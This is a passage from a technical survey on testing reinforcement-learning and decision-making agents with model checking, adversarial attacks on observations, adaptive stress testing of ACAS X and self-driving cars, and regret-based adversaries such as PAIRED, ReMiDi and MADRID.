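*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* applies the oracle to language models that explain the decisions of other agents. These explanations rely on facts about the environment, such as that an action was the best available or that a state leaves no way to reach the goal. The test checks the models' knowledge of these facts directly by comparing their answers with Storm's. It covers ten categories of question and seven small environments, including the river-crossing puzzle with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, and a task of scheduling jobs before a deadline. For each category, the test uses up to 20 cases that are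 likely to be hard. For questions about the best action, for example, it favours states where few of the available actions are optimal.

| Language model | Selected hard cases | 
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (with step-by-step reasoning) | 85% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70% |
| Random answers | 51% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 43% |

The smallest model did worse than chance on the hard cases, but on randomly chosen cases it scored 55%, about the same as random answers (54%). Scores also differed widely between environments, which the averages don't show. Qwen3.5 always named a best action in the river-crossing puzzle, but did so in only 25% of the selected states in the scheduling task, where random answers scored 30%.

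The method for selecting hard cases had only a modest effect. In 220 comparisons with random selection, it lowered scores in 75, raised them in 61 and made no difference in 84. Each model answered each question only once, and the prompts were handwritten, so different wording could shift the scores. According to the paper, a model that names the best action when asked may still fail to reach the goal as an agent.

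### Checking a trained policy

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduces a tool of the same name that works out a neural network's choices state by state, since the network does not come with a list of them. The tool starts from the initial state, runs the network to get an action, and adds only the states which that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until none are left. The result is a Markov chain, a model with probabilities but no open choices, which Storm can then check. The tool uses only the network's outputs, so the network's size and design do not matter.

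Gross and colleagues use Frozen Lake as one of their examples, a four-by-four grid in which an agent tries to reach a frisbee without falling through a hole in the ice. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability one third and otherwise slips to one side or the other. They trained a policy and found that it falls into the water with probability 0.18. Solving the equation for the best policy on this grid gives a probability of 14/17, or about 0.82, of reaching the frisbee, so even the best policy falls with probability of about 0.18. The trained policy is therefore optimal to the accuracy reported, and its falls are due to random slips.

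By contrast, an agent that always tries to move up from its starting corner never falls in, because it can only slip sideways along the top row, which has no holes. However, it also never reaches the frisbee.

The same approach works for language models. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) turn each state into a written prompt and treat the model's reply as an action. They fix the random seeds so that the same prompt always gets the same reply, and they give the model no memory of earlier steps. The open-weight models they tested generally did worse than policies trained by deep reinforcement learning.

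### Exact attacks compared with heuristics

An exact optimum also shows how much a weaker adversary misses. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022) let an adversary change one number in a trained agent's observations by a limited amount. In each state, they give the agent every permitted false reading and record the actions it takes. These actions become the available choices in an MDP, and Storm finds the sequence of false readings that makes a chosen failure most likely.

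They compare this optimum with two heuristic attacks. Both use the network's gradients, which indicate how to change an observation to push the network away from its preferred action. One, like the exact attack, changes a single number in the observation, and the other may change the whole observation. The table shows how much each attack raised the probability of failure, which was zero without an attack in all three cases.

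| Failure | Falsified number | Optimal | One-number heuristic | Whole-observation heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger on board | Fuel level, by up to 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Taxi drives on forever with its second passenger | "Done" signal, by up to 1 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Trader goes bankrupt | Selling price, by up to 1 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

A tester who used only the whole-observation heuristic would have concluded that all three agents were safe from these failures. Planning helps with the taxi's fuel failure, for example, because the failure occurs only if the taxi picks up a passenger before it runs out of fuel, so the adversary has to let it drive correctly at first. An attack that interferes at every step can prevent the pickup and so never cause the failure.

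The exact method finds the best attack only among the changes it is allowed to make. In a power-grid task, the heuristic that changes the whole observation raised the probability of a blackout by 0.98, slightly more than the 0.95 from the optimal attack that changes a single number. The exact method can also prove that an attack is impossible, as it did for one other taxi failure, where no change of up to 1 in the "done" signal had any effect.

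### Adversaries that change the probabilities

An adversary may instead change the probabilities of the environment. Storm supports interval MDPs, in which each transition probability can lie anywhere within a given range. If the adversary may choose new probabilities at every visit to a state, value iteration still works, as it does for robust MDPs. The problem is harder if the adversary must choose one set of probabilities for the whole run.

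Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis (2021) study this harder version in *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems*. They fix the agent's policy and let the adversary change selected transition probabilities by at most ε each. A run may pass through the same altered transition several times, so the probability of success is generally not a simple function of the changes. They use an iterative search that calls PRISM at each step. The search can stop at an attack that no small change improves even though a stronger one exists, so optimality is no longer guaranteed.

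In Oakley and colleagues' five-by-five grids, the agent normally has a more than 95% chance of reaching its goal within 200 steps. With ε = 0.3, an adversary that controls a fifth of the states and can create new transitions reduces this chance to nearly zero. An adversary that controls 12% of the states and can only alter existing transitions reduces it to 85%. Oakley and colleagues do not compare the agent with the best policy for the altered grid, so these figures measure the damage an adversary can do, not the quality of the agent's decisions.

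### Limits and workarounds

A model checker's answers are exact only for the model it is given. Suppose a tester's model of the parcel robot's building has the usual 20 minutes for a blocked short corridor, but the real figure is 45. At p = 0.2, the short corridor then takes 12.2 minutes on average, so the long one is the better choice. The oracle would still fail a robot for taking the long corridor, and nothing in the output would show that the model was wrong.

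The sepsis model has the same weakness. It groups patients into 716 clinical states and takes its probabilities from hospital records from 2001 to 2012. Gross found that the trained policy relied mostly on how much fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. The policy is optimal in the model, but he warns that it may not work for patients outside the model. Using ranges of probabilities reduces the dependence on exact figures, but the best action may differ across the range, in which case the oracle cannot produce a single ranking.

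Hidden states cause a more basic difficulty. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that planning in POMDPs is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every POMDP whether some policy reaches the goal with more than a given probability. An agent's belief can keep changing with each new observation, so there may be infinitely many beliefs. Undecidability affects the comparator more than the agent under test. If the agent has a finite memory, a tester can add that memory to the state and compute the agent's return as usual, but may be unable to compute how much better another policy could do.

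A finite horizon makes the problem solvable, because only finitely many sequences of observations can occur. But their number grows quickly, and with two possible observations per step it exceeds a million after 20 steps. A short horizon can also make good decisions look bad. A robot that stops to recharge appears to waste time if the horizon ends before its battery would have run out. Discounting limits this error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, everything after the first 100 steps adds at most 0.95¹⁰⁰ / 0.05, or about 0.12, to the return.

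Even without hidden states, models quickly become too large to check, which is known as state explosion. One of the COOL-MC examples has an agent and two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. Each of the three can be in 100 places, which gives a million combinations, and a fourth object would multiply that by 100. The full MDP has about 118.6 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. Fixing the trained policy reduced the transitions to 29.3 million. COOL-MC then took 52 minutes to build the model and Storm took 4 minutes to check it, but the check failed on a 12 × 12 grid.

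Fixing the agent's policy saves memory, but it doesn't show how the agent compares with the best policy. On the 10 × 10 grid, the tester learns that the agent avoids a collision for 471 steps on average, but not whether the best policy would average 480 or 5,000. A planner that searches only part of the model can sometimes give an approximate result for comparison.

Abstraction shrinks the model by merging similar states. For example, COOL-MC can treat several fuel levels as one and allow every action that the policy would take at any of them. Storm then returns a best and a worst case, and the true result lies between them. This makes the result less precise. If a tester merges p = 0.3 with p = 0.45, the model allows the threshold robot to take either corridor in the merged state. At p = 0.3, the bounds on its average time are then 8.8 and 10 minutes, so the tester cannot rule out a mistake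 of 1.2 minutes, although the robot makes none.

Sampling avoids building the model. The tester runs the agent many times in a simulator and averages the results, which requires little memory however many states there are. The result is an estimate, and rare events are easy to miss. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 runs on average, a test of 1,000 runs will miss it about 90% of the time. Finding such failures in a large simulation requires an adversary that steers the runs towards them.

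## Simulation searches for the most likely failures

Adaptive stress testing steers a simulation towards failures without listing every state, so it can handle systems too large for a model checker. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) treats the simulator as a black box, so the search does not need access to its internal workings. At each time step, an adversary chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a turn by a nearby aircraft, and the agent under test reacts according to its fixed policy.

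### The most likely failure

Let p(x_t | s_t) be the probability of disturbance x_t when the simulator is in state s_t, and let E be the set of states that the tester counts as failures. For a run that ends at step T, the adversary's problem is

max over x_0, …, x_{T−1} of p(x_0 | s_0) × p(x_1 | s_1) × … × p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1}), subject to s_T in E.

The probabilities matter because an unrestricted adversary can nearly always cause a failure. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment.

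Suppose the parcel robot makes three trips through the short corridor, with a 0.2 probability of a blockage on each. The run fails if the trips take more than 40 minutes in total. Two blockages bring the total to 44 minutes, and three bring it to 60. An adversary that seeks the lowest return picks three blockages, which have a probability of 0.2³ = 0.008. Adaptive stress testing picks two blockages and one clear trip, a sequence with a probability of 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.032.

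Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, so Lee and colleagues turn the product into a sum by taking logarithms. The adversary's reward is

- log p(x_t | s_t) at each step before the end;
- a constant R_E, zero or more, if the run ends in a failure;
- −d if the run ends without one, where d measures how far it was from failing.

The last term guides the search before it has found any failures. The tester must make the gap between R_E and −d large enough that any failure scores higher than any safe run. With R_E = 0 and d in minutes, the failures with two and three blockages score −3.4 and −4.8. The run with one blockage finishes 12 minutes inside the limit and scores −2.1 − 12 = −14.1. If the tester measured d in hours, that safe run would score −2.3 and beat both failures.

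Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the most likely failure puts an upper bound on the probability of every other failure. This bound applies to each individual sequence, not to the total probability of failure. The robot can fail through two blockages, in any of three orders, or through three blockages, so the total is 3 × 0.032 + 0.008 = 0.104, more than three times the bound of 0.032.

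### How the search works

Many simulators do not expose their state. Lee and colleagues tested software that came as a compiled program with a hidden memory. Their adversary therefore chooses seeds, the numbers that determine the simulator's random draws and thus the disturbances. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search can return to an earlier state by replaying the seeds that led to it.

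They use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the seed sequences it has tried. Each round has five steps.

1. Reset the simulator to its starting state.
2. At each state already in the tree, either draw a new seed or reuse the one with the highest value of Q(s, x) + c√(ln N(s) / N(s, x)). Here Q(s, x) is the average score after using seed x in state s, N(s) counts the visits to s, and N(s, x) counts the uses of x there. The second term favours seeds that the search has rarely tried, and c sets its weight.
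3. On reaching a state outside the tree, add it and finish the run with random seeds.
4. Add up the rewards and update Q for the seeds chosen within the tree.
5. Save the run if it has the highest score so far.

The search also limits how many seeds it tries in each state, because otherwise it would keep drawing new ones and never learn which are good. With Lee and colleagues' settings, it has tried about 25 seeds in a state after 100 visits.

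Deep reinforcement learning can replace the tree with a neural network that maps the simulator's state to a probability distribution over disturbances. The network can apply what it learns in one state to similar states, whereas a tree search treats each seed as unrelated to the others. Neither solver is guaranteed to find an optimal adversary in a limited time. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer warn that the search can settle on a failure that is more likely than similar failures but not the most likely overall, and that its results depend on accurate models of everyone in the scenario.

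### Aircraft on a collision course

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted it as a failure when two aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The simulated pilots obeyed a first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew the rest of the time, and a statistical model based on radar data supplied the probabilities.

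The search found failures in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random sampling with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. The 18% does not estimate collision risk, because the encounters started in positions likely to lead to trouble and the adversary then chose rare manoeuvres. In separate simulations of about six million encounters, ACAS X had a failure probability of about 0.00017. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters.

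In one three-aircraft failure, ACAS X instructed all three pilots to climb at the same rate, so the aircraft approached each other without gaining any vertical separation. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each aircraft had received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it. In some other failures, an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated towards another just as they were about to pass, leaving too little time for any instruction to work.

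### A car at a pedestrian crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) compares the two solvers on a simulated car that approaches a crossing at 25 miles per hour. The adversary controls the pedestrians' acceleration and adds errors to the car's measurements of their positions and speeds. The score penalises unusual disturbances, so a score closer to zero means a more likely collision.

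| Pedestrians at the start | Simulator steps, one tree search | Simulator steps, deep learning | Score, tree search | Score, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m from the lane's centre | 4.9 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One, 4 m from the lane's centre | 18,500 | 800,000 | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two | 16.1 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Deep learning found more likely collisions than tree search in all three scenarios. Part of the gap comes from small measurement errors that the tree search did not remove, but deep learning's collisions are still more likely if we ignore those errors. The evidence on speed is weaker. Koren and colleagues report that deep learning needed less than 1% as many steps, but they multiply the average number of steps in a tree search by 100 because, they say, a single run does not give enough confidence. Their table lists the steps for a single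 run, and in the second scenario a single tree search took far fewer steps than deep learning. Even after the multiplication, deep learning needed 43% as many steps as tree search in that scenario.

### Learning from weaker agents

A search that relies on reported failures gets little guidance when the agent almost never fails. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, solve this by learning from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often during training. They train a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To test the final agent, they draw many starting conditions at random, run the agent from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeat until it fails.

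They tested five agents on each of two tasks: driving a simulated car without hitting a wall and keeping a simulated human body standing. The table shows the median number of runs needed to find a failure, and the median of the savings for each agent.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

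The savings in time are smaller because the predictor needs training. On the standing task, random testing took 77 hours on average to find a failure, while training the predictor and running the search took 76 minutes, about 61 times faster. Uesato and colleagues also tried restarting the agent from conditions in which it had failed during training. This often beat random testing on the standing task, but one agent had learned to handle all of those conditions and still failed in others.

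The predictor can also help estimate the total probability of failure, which can't be determined from the most likely failure alone. The tester runs more tests in dangerous conditions and gives each failure there less weight to compensate. For example, if icy tracks make up 1% of real conditions but 50% of the tests, each failure on ice counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. On the standing task, this method needed 15,000 runs to get within a factor of three of the true probability 95% of the time, while random testing needed 510,000.

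The approach assumes that the final agent fails in similar ways to the weaker ones, so the predictor may miss a new kind of failure. It also favours starting conditions that were hard for the whole family of agents. Some of these may be hard for any agent, so a high predicted probability of failure is poor evidence of a bad decision.

### Adversaries that follow rules

*Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2019) trains an adversary to cause failures while obeying rules of reasonable behaviour, such as speed limits. The rules are ranked, and breaking a high-priority rule brings a larger penalty than breaking only lower ones. The adversary is rewarded for causing a failure only if it obeys every rule. The trained adversary reacts to the agent, so a tester can reuse it after changing the agent or the starting positions. A fixed list of disturbances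 would often stop working after such a change.

In a simple test, the adversary chased an agent around a 4 × 4 grid. It caught the agent from 163 of 240 starting positions (68%), compared with about 10% for adversaries with random policies. Without retraining, the same adversary caught the agent from 70% of positions on a 5 × 5 grid but 9% on a 10 × 10 grid, where a random adversary caught it from 0.3%.

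Qin and colleagues also trained adversaries to drive near a simulated car. One drove in front of a car with adaptive cruise control, staying between a minimum and a maximum speed, and caused a collision in about 55% of runs. Another merged into the car's lane and caused a collision in 71% of runs after 2.5 hours of training and 76% after 9.4 hours. A rule required it to merge more than a set distance ahead of the car. Whether the car could have avoided the collision depends on that distance and on how hard the adversary then braked.

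The savings in these studies cannot be used to rank the methods, because each study tested a different system and made a different comparison. Lee and colleagues gave both searches the same computing time, Uesato and colleagues counted runs, and Qin and colleagues compared success rates with those of random adversaries. A fair comparison would need the same agent, the same permitted disturbances and the same scenario. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) lists four levels of detail for describing a scenario: functional, abstract, logical and concrete. A concrete scenario fixes every value, such as a pedestrian's starting position, while a less detailed one leaves values for the search to choose. A search with more values to choose may find more failures even if its method is no better.

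### Could the agent have avoided the failure?

A car travelling at 11.2 metres per second (25 miles per hour), with brakes that slow it by 6 metres per second every second, needs 11.2² / (2 × 6), or about 10.5 metres, to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead, braking cannot prevent a collision. At 5 metres per second, the car would need only about 2.1 metres, so it could have stopped in time if it had noticed the pedestrian approaching and slowed down earlier.

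Koren and colleagues found this fault in their second crossing scenario, where the car ignored the pedestrian until they were in the road. They blamed the pedestrians for the collisions in the other two scenarios, and suggested that future searches count only collisions for which the car is responsible. This restriction would require formal rules for assigning blame, and it could hide some bad decisions, since a good driver avoids many collisions that would have been someone else's fault.

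A tester can check avoidability more directly by keeping the adversary's disturbances fixed and letting a planner choose the agent's actions. The planner first takes over at the last step before the failure, then one step earlier, and so on back to the start of the run. If it tries every possible sequence of actions and none prevents the failure, the failure was unavoidable and the tester can discard it. A planner that tries only some sequences can show that a failure was avoidable, but not that it was unavoidable.

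Even an avoidable failure may follow from a good decision, because the planner has advance information about the disturbances that the robot lacks. In the three-trip example, the planner could take the long corridor on one of the blocked trips and finish in 34 minutes, but the short corridor was still the right choice if the robot's task was to minimise average time. If staying within the 40-minute limit mattered more, the robot should have taken the long corridor every time, for a total of 30 minutes. To judge the decision, the tester should therefore try each available action against many random disturbances and compare the average results, including any penalty for breaking the limit.

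### Failures that another system avoids

Differential adaptive stress testing searches for cases in which the tested system fails and a baseline system does not. Lee and colleagues run two copies of the simulator with the same seeds, one for each system. The adversary's total score is

(R_E if the tested system fails, otherwise −d₁) − (R_E if the baseline fails, otherwise −d₂) + the log probabilities of the disturbances in both copies,

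where d₁ and d₂ measure how far each system was from failing. As with regret, the subtraction discourages the adversary from choosing situations that are hopeless for everyone.

Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was designed to replace. They searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters and kept the ten best runs from each. In 28 of these runs, from 10 different encounters, ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. When they swapped the two systems, they found 39 runs, from 22 encounters, in which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not. In one of these 39 runs, TCAS told the aircraft to cross in altitude and then reversed its instructions shortly before they crossed. According to Lee and colleagues, the original instructions might have worked if TCAS had not reversed them, while ACAS X avoided the problem by deciding early that the aircraft should not cross.

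This comparison comes closer to testing decision quality, because both systems receive the same kinds of input and one of them avoided the failure. But once the systems give different instructions, the same seed can produce different disturbances in the two copies of the simulation, so the baseline may have had an easier run. A tester can check this by replaying the encounter with many seeds and comparing how often each system fails.

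A policy that is worse overall can also do better in a single encounter. TCAS avoided some collisions by alerting the pilots earlier than ACAS X did. But in one set of 293,101 simulated encounters, TCAS issued 252,656 alerts, compared with 121,267 for ACAS X. ACAS X also had a lower collision risk in large simulations. Similarly, the always-long robot beats the threshold robot on a blocked day.

### Do the failures happen outside the simulator?

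Some failures exist only because the simulator is too crude. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) describes a method that searches a fast, crude simulator first and then tries to reproduce each failure in a detailed one. The adversary starts ten steps before the end of the failed run and searches for a similar failure. Whenever it succeeds, the starting point moves four steps earlier. If it fails at five starting points in a row, the method discards the failure as a product of the crude simulator.

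They tested this on a car at a crossing, simplifying the simulator in several ways. The table shows three of them.

| Simplification | Detailed steps, direct search | Detailed steps, starting from a cheap failure | Cheap steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 44,800 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
| Values rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| No filter for noisy measurements | 44,800 | 2,750 | 112,000 |

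The method needed far fewer steps in the detailed simulator than a direct search did, but in the last two cases it took more steps in total. In the last case, it saves time only if a step in the less detailed simulator takes less than about 38% as long as a step in the detailed one.

A detailed simulator may still model the real world incorrectly. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) describes tests of an underwater vehicle in real water. Mullins worked on the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which searches for pairs of similar scenarios in which the vehicle behaves very differently. For example, a small change in the starting battery level can determine whether the vehicle continues its mission or returns early. From 120,000 simulated scenarios, the team chose five such pairs to test at a US Navy site in November 2017.

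The first pair confirmed the simulation's prediction that the vehicle would enter a forbidden area when a waypoint lay too close to that area. The fifth pair also matched the simulation, though bad weather allowed only one run. In the second pair, the vehicle abandoned a waypoint as predicted but then followed a different route. In the third and fourth pairs, both scenarios initially led to the same behaviour, and the predicted difference appeared only after the team adjusted them by hand. The real currents had almost no relation to the forecasts used in the simulation, and the vehicle's speed also differed. Mullins concludes that the tests validated the simulation because all the targeted behaviours occurred, but the third and fourth pairs are weaker evidence because they needed these adjustments.

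A sharp change in behaviour can be correct. The threshold robot switches corridors at p = 0.375, where it should. If it switched at 0.5, it would lose up to 2 minutes on average for values of p between the two thresholds. This kind of search can find where an agent changes its decision, but the tester needs a model or a better agent to work out where the decision should change.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared simulated and physical tests of a self-driving car. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and then continued. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. A program sampled these values, simulated each case and checked the result against a formal safety requirement. The researchers then repeated selected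 cases at a test track in California, using a real car and a pedestrian dummy.

Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and one of these led to a collision. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were safe on the track. The simulation was therefore useful for choosing track tests, but more than a third of the failures it predicted did not occur on the track. Some variation came from the car's software, which could behave differently in repeated simulations of the same case.

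Fremont and colleagues identify perception, prediction and planning as possible sources of the unsafe behaviour. If the car didn't detect the pedestrian, driving on may have been a reasonable decision given what it had perceived. A tester would need the car's internal logs to distinguish this from a case where it detected the pedestrian but made a bad decision.

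## Experiments with adversaries trained to expose regret

Differential stress testing needs an existing system to compare with the one under test. PAIRED, a method by Dennis and colleagues, instead trains the comparator together with the adversary. It has three learners. The protagonist is the agent they want to train, the antagonist serves as the comparator, and the adversary designs the environments. Each round of training has five steps.

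1. The adversary designs an environment. For a maze, it places the agent first, then the goal, then the obstacles one at a time.
2. The protagonist makes several attempts at the maze.
3. The antagonist makes several attempts at the same maze.
4. The program estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
5. The adversary and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. All three then adjust their policies.

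As with the closed corridors, an unreachable goal gives the adversary no reward. If faster solutions score higher, the adversary gets more reward from easy mazes than from hard ones while the protagonist fails at both. Suppose the protagonist scores 0 in two mazes, while the antagonist scores 0.9 in the short one and 0.5 in the long one. The short maze gives the adversary more reward until the protagonist learns to solve it, and then the long maze does. The mazes therefore tend to get harder during training.

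### The equilibrium result and its assumptions

Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED produces a minimax-regret policy under two conditions. The three learners must be in a Nash equilibrium, meaning none can gain by changing its policy alone. The adversary and antagonist must also be unable to gain by changing their policies together.

The corridor example shows why the second condition matters. Suppose the robots do not know p, the protagonist and the antagonist both always take the long corridor, and the adversary always sets p = 1. Neither robot can gain by switching to the short corridor, which is blocked. The adversary cannot gain by changing p, because both robots take 10 minutes whatever p is. This is a Nash equilibrium with a measured regret of zero, but the protagonist's true regret at p = 0 is 6 minutes. The adversary and the antagonist would expose this regret only if the adversary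 switched to p = 0 and the antagonist switched to the short corridor at the same time.

Without the second condition, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment. That is true here, since both robots behave identically, but it doesn't show how good either of them is. Training may also never reach an equilibrium.

Agents were trained in three ways and then tested in mazes they had not seen. The table shows how often they reached the goal in the two hardest mazes with published figures.

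| Test maze | PAIRED | Adversary seeking the lowest return | Random mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 50 attempts, ten by each of five separately trained agents, so 18% means nine successes. In another experiment, adversaries applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. PAIRED's adversary kept the task solvable, but the one trained to minimize the robot's return made it impossible at full strength, and the robot's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training.

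These results are about the agents that PAIRED produces, so they are only indirect evidence that its adversary would be good at finding faults in a finished agent.

### Using the method on a frozen agent

To turn PAIRED into a test, the tester replaces the protagonist with the agent under test and stops updating it. The adversary and the antagonist then search together for the highest regret, measured against the antagonist's learned policy instead of the best possible one. The equilibrium result no longer applies because the agent is not learning, but if the antagonist's average return is higher than the agent's, that is still proof of regret.

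Testing a finished agent requires a much stronger antagonist than training one does. PAIRED's two agents both start untrained, so either can overtake the other, but an antagonist trained from scratch may never catch up with a finished agent. A tester could start the antagonist as a copy of the agent under test and continue training it in the environments the adversary designs.

The adversary's reward also has to encourage it to find new faults. During training, the protagonist eventually learns to solve a maze, so the adversary has to find another. A frozen agent makes the same mistake every time, so the adversary can keep earning the same reward from one maze. The tester should save each fault and stop rewarding the adversary for repeating it.

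If the adversary settles on one maze, the antagonist can memorise where the goal is, while the agent under test still has to look for it. To remove this information advantage, the tester can move the goal among several places that look the same from the starting position and compare average returns over all of them.

### Repairs to the learned adversary

PAIRED often performs worse in practice than the theory suggests. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), the adversary must set more than 169 values to design a maze and receives no reward until the maze is complete. It often stops exploring early and keeps producing a narrow range of mazes.

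A different problem appeared in a car-racing task, where the adversary designed each track by placing 12 control points. The adversary found simple tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist could not. After five million training steps, the protagonist still could not drive simple round tracks.

Mediratta and colleagues tried rewarding all three learners for varied behaviour and training the protagonist to copy the antagonist. They also tested Robust PLR, which generates mazes at random and trains the agent on those with the highest estimated regret. The table shows the average success rate in 12 unseen mazes after training on mazes with at most 25 obstacles.

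| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original PAIRED | 24% |
| PAIRED with a reward for variety | 45% |
| PAIRED with copying | 18% |
| PAIRED with both | 59% |
| Robust PLR | 64% |

The last two results are too close to separate with five training runs each. A learned adversary can therefore match a method that selects from random mazes, but these experiments don't show that it is better.

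For a tester, only the first problem is a fault in the method, because an adversary that stops exploring will miss other weaknesses. The reward for variety is therefore useful in a test too, and it could also help the adversary and the antagonist escape the false equilibrium in the corridors. But a simple track that the antagonist can drive and the agent cannot is what a tester is looking for. Copying the antagonist would repair the agent, which is the developer's job after the test.

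### When the highest regret is unavoidable

Even an accurate regret-seeking adversary may return the wrong environments. Theory predicts this for pairs of mazes that look alike, and Beukman and colleagues confirmed it in experiments. In one experiment, the agent pulls one of 64 levers and receives 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. The adversary chooses whether to show the agent which lever is correct. If it hides the answer, the rewards are 10 and −10 instead.

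When the answer is hidden, the agent can do no better than guess, for an average reward of 10 × (1/64 − 63/64), or about −9.7. A comparator given the answer receives 10, so the regret is about 19.7 and the agent cannot reduce it. An agent that guesses even when it can see the answer has a regret of only about 2, but all of it is avoidable. An adversary that maximises regret therefore chooses the case where the answer is hidden.

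Beukman and colleagues trained agents with Robust PLR, using exact regret to select the environments. The agents trained almost entirely with hidden answers and failed when the answer was visible. In their own method, ReMiDi, an adversary first finds the environments with the highest regret. ReMiDi then preserves the agent's behaviour in those environments and starts a new adversary, which can choose only environments that the agent can distinguish from the earlier ones. Agents trained with ReMiDi always pulled the correct lever when they could see the answer. When the answer was hidden, agents trained with either method succeeded about once in 64 attempts, the best rate possible by guessing.

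A similar experiment used simulated walking robots. Some environments required the robot to perform an arbitrary action that it could not know. Agents trained with Robust PLR then walked poorly even with no disturbances. The four-legged Ant had an average return of −50 after training with Robust PLR, compared with 257 after training with ReMiDi.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to show the problem, and they note that it has not been serious in many earlier benchmarks, partly because existing methods estimate regret imperfectly. The problem may therefore get worse as the estimates improve.

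In a test, an adversary of this kind could use its whole budget on hidden answers and never reveal that the agent ignores visible ones. A tester can avoid this as ReMiDi does, by setting aside the environments that the agent cannot tell apart and searching again among the rest. The tester must then know which observations are possible in each environment. Beukman and colleagues could compute these exactly in their tasks.

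Excluding environments can also hide mistakes. If lever 7 were correct half the time, an agent that chose each lever equally often would be choosing badly, even though it couldn't see the answers. A comparator given how often each lever is correct, but not the answer on a particular trial, would reveal this mistake.

### A fixed football team

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) introduces MADRID, the closest use of regret as a test of a finished agent. The paper tests TiZero, a policy for a simulated football game with 11 players per side. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computer cluster and was the strongest known policy for the game. Each of the ten outfield players chooses its own actions, such as passing, shooting or sprinting.

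MADRID searches over starting positions for the ball and the 20 outfield players instead of training an adversary, and compares TiZero with 51 reference policies. Of these, 48 are earlier versions of TiZero saved during its training, and three are bots that come with the game. The search divides the pitch into 160 cells for the ball's position and keeps one starting position for each combination of cell and reference policy, 8,160 in all.

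The search begins with random positions. It then repeatedly selects a saved position, moves the players and the ball by small random amounts, and estimates TiZero's regret in the new position. The new position replaces the one saved for the same cell and reference policy if its estimated regret is higher. Because each cell keeps its own highest-regret position, a severe weakness near the goal cannot displace weaknesses found elsewhere on the pitch.

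Regret is estimated by having the reference policy play one side against TiZero, and then having TiZero play the same side against itself. A game counts 1 if that side scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if neither happens within 128 steps. The regret is the reference policy's result minus TiZero's, averaged over four repetitions. If the reference policy scores in all four of its games and TiZero scores in one of its four, with no other goals, the estimate is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The highest possible value is 2.

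In random starting positions, average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero was better overall than the reference policies. MADRID still found positions with high regret all over the pitch. In about 90% of the positions it saved, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero, and the reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time. One position had an estimated regret of 1.75, so in nearly every repetition the reference policy scored and TiZero conceded.

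Samvelyan and colleagues watched the games and identified several weaknesses.

- TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, which gave the other team a free kick. The reference policies kept the ball and scored.
- It sometimes shot into its own goal.
- Its defenders tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, and an opponent who moved slowly with the ball could walk past three of them.
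- It shot from narrow angles when the reference policies first moved to a better position.
- It kept the ball when a teammate had a better chance of scoring, while even the easiest bot passed.

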